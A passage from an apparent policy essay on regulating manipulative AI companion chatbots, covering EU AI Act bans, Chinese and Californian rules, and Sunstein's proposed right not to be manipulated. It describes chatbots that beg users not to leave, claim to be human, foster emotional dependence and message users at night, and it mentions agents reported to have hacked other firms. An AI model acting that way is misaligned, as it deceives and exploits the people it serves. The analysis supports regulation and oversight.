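| Intent | The system seems to plan how the behaviour will serve an objective | Researchers don't agree on what counts as planning |
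| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | People may be wrong about what influenced them |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without the system's action | Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise |

Intent in this sense doesn't require consciousness. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition in which a system intends an action if it takes that action, could have done something else, and expects no alternative to serve its aims better. Researchers can look for signs of intent by changing the situation. A chatbot's begging is probably intentional if the chatbot begs only the users who give in to it and switches to flattery when begging stops working.

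Harm raises the same baseline problem as threats do. To decide whether the chatbot harmed the neighbour, we have to compare how she is with how she would have been without it. She might have joined a choir or spent every evening alone. Researchers have tried to estimate how people would have changed anyway, but they still have to choose what "without the system" means and which changes count as bad.

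Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. By that test, the begging chatbot coerces the neighbour if she sees what it is doing and resents it. This seems wrong, because she can close the window whenever she likes. A law that covered only covert influence would miss much of what makes companion apps objectionable.

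In 2023, Carroll and colleagues found no reliable way to measure manipulation. Researchers have since measured parts of it. De Freitas and colleagues studied farewells, and Sofroniew and colleagues studied a model's internal states. But nobody has used these methods to show that a companion app begs users to stay because it has planned to keep them. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues observe that evaluations tend to examine models in isolation and neglect how people and AI systems affect each other.

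Lawmakers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking whether a company was careful instead of what it or its chatbot intended. Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, follows the philosopher Michael Klenk in arguing that people can manipulate others through negligence, for example by spreading misinformation without caring whether it is true. A company is negligent in a similar way if it rewards its chatbot for long conversations and never checks how the chatbot prolongs them. Financial law already uses both approaches. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

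### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
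3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People therefore decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition draws on all three accounts. Subliminal techniques are hidden influence, and deceptive techniques are trickery. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, which is close to pressure. But none of the accounts requires significant harm.

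In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering systems that learn to manipulate or deceive without anyone intending it, even though the ban uses the word "purposefully". A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and it took appropriate precautions, so the standard resembles negligence. Labelling a chatbot as AI doesn't necessarily protect a company, because the Commission says chatbots may still distort people's behaviour, and break the ban, when users know they are talking to an AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

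The begging chatbot probably wouldn't break Article 5(1)(a) by keeping the neighbour up for a few minutes, because that isn't significant harm. It might if months of pleading made her so dependent on it that she became ill. One of the Commission's examples of psychological harm is a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour. The Commission also gives an example of a lawful companion app, which uses human-like warmth to keep people engaged without causing unhealthy attachment. The guidelines list factors such as how severe and lasting the harm is, but the company still has to judge when attachment becomes unhealthy.

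A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. It could apply if a chatbot exploited the neighbour's age-related confusion and caused her significant harm. Loneliness alone doesn't count because anyone can be lonely, but the Commission says exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a).

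The Act has also required chatbots to identify themselves as automated systems since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, compared with up to €35 million or 7% for breaking Article 5.

Phillips records in *The Ticker Tape* that in November 2026 a character on Character.ai still answered "Yes, I am" when asked whether it was human. Another, playing Oscar Wilde, claimed to be "quite human". The first character's answer is more likely to mislead, since few people would believe they were talking to Wilde. A trickery rule would forbid the false answer itself, even where a notice elsewhere on the screen might satisfy a disclosure rule.

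The first reported uses of the powers of the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces parts of the Act, have concerned other matters. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. The requests covered safety, security and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

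Individuals can complain too, but they have to identify themselves, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A lonely person may not want to tell an official about her attachment to a chatbot, and someone who hasn't noticed the manipulation can't report it.

### Rules about attachment in China and California

China's rules focus more on emotional attachment than on manipulation techniques. Five government agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) says they cover services that simulate human personality in continuous emotional interactions with users. The rules exclude task-focused tools such as customer service chatbots, according to CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction*. Providers must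 look for signs of emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and limit excessive use.

Suppose the neighbour talks for six hours a day to a charming chatbot that never begs or lies. On all three accounts, it may not be manipulating her, but the Chinese limit on excessive use could still apply. Just Security argues that the United States should likewise treat emotional dependency as a risk for people of all ages. Doing so could help people whose dependence grows so gradually that no one can identify a particular manipulative message. But a compulsory limit overrides an adult's judgement about how to spend her evenings, and one objection to manipulation was that it disrespects her judgement.

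The case for limits is stronger for children. On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act. Roeingh (2026) reports in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that companies offering AI companions that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh asks how a company could test for harm that appears only over time. It could follow users for months, but many children might become dependent before the results arrived.

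California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, relies more on disclosure. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. None of these duties would stop a chatbot that is labelled as AI from begging an adult not to end the conversation.

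Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that people can sue under the Californian law without waiting for a regulator. Mills also reports that companion companies have settled five wrongful-death cases, and that Italy fined Replika €5 million under data protection law. These cases show that companion apps can be costly for companies, but the settlements came before a court could decide whether an app's design was manipulative, and the Italian fine concerned a different law.

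### A right not to be manipulated

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a right not to be manipulated, which would cover more than AI. In *Manipulation*, he compares liars and deceivers to thieves, because they often try to take people's money, time, votes or sympathy without their consent. The comparison fits the begging chatbot, which takes the neighbour's time and sympathy under false pretences if it feels nothing.

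The main objection to such a right is that it could forbid too much. Sunstein's test cases include a credit card advertisement full of happy, elegant people, frightening health warnings on cigarette packets, and a father who reminds his adult son of the hard years spent raising him. All three try to arouse emotions, but few people would want the law to ban them all. A strict rule against trickery could stop a chatbot from saying "I'm so sorry" to someone whose dog has died. Sunstein also thinks manipulation can be justified, for instance when a doctor manipulates a patient to protect her health.

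The Commission deals with this objection by exempting lawful persuasion, ordinary advertising and systems unlikely to cause significant harm. These exemptions protect warmth and useful advice, but they also allow some hidden influence. For example, the Commission says a therapeutic chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because their discomfort is temporary and their health improves. Someone who objects to hidden influence would want the users to agree to the techniques first.

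The guidelines also distinguish persuasion partly by whether it aligns the interests of both sides. This is a poor test because someone selling a house can persuade a buyer honestly while caring only about the price.

In an earlier article, *Manipulation as Theft*, Sunstein acknowledged that a general legal right could be too vague and too broad, and suggested starting with bans on particular practices. In another of his test cases, a hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" without mentioning $90 in compulsory fees. Lawmakers can require hotels to include the fees in the advertised price without first defining manipulation. They could also require companion apps to let users leave the first time they say goodbye, and ban claims of loneliness or suffering that the company can't support.

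Narrow bans are also easier to enforce. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the day the ban took effect, the Commission used its powers under another law to ask Google, Apple and Meta about the availability of such apps. Officials can search app stores for apps that generate nude images of people, but they would have to examine many conversations to find a chatbot that fosters dependence.

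A company could obey a rule against pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye and still make money from their dependence. Its chatbot might let a user go to bed, then message her at three in the morning to say that it can't sleep. Lawmakers could ban that too, but a system rewarded for the time users spend with it may find new methods faster than lawmakers can ban them. The law would therefore also need to give companies a general duty to test what their chatbots have learned to do and to change any rewards that teach them to manipulate users.
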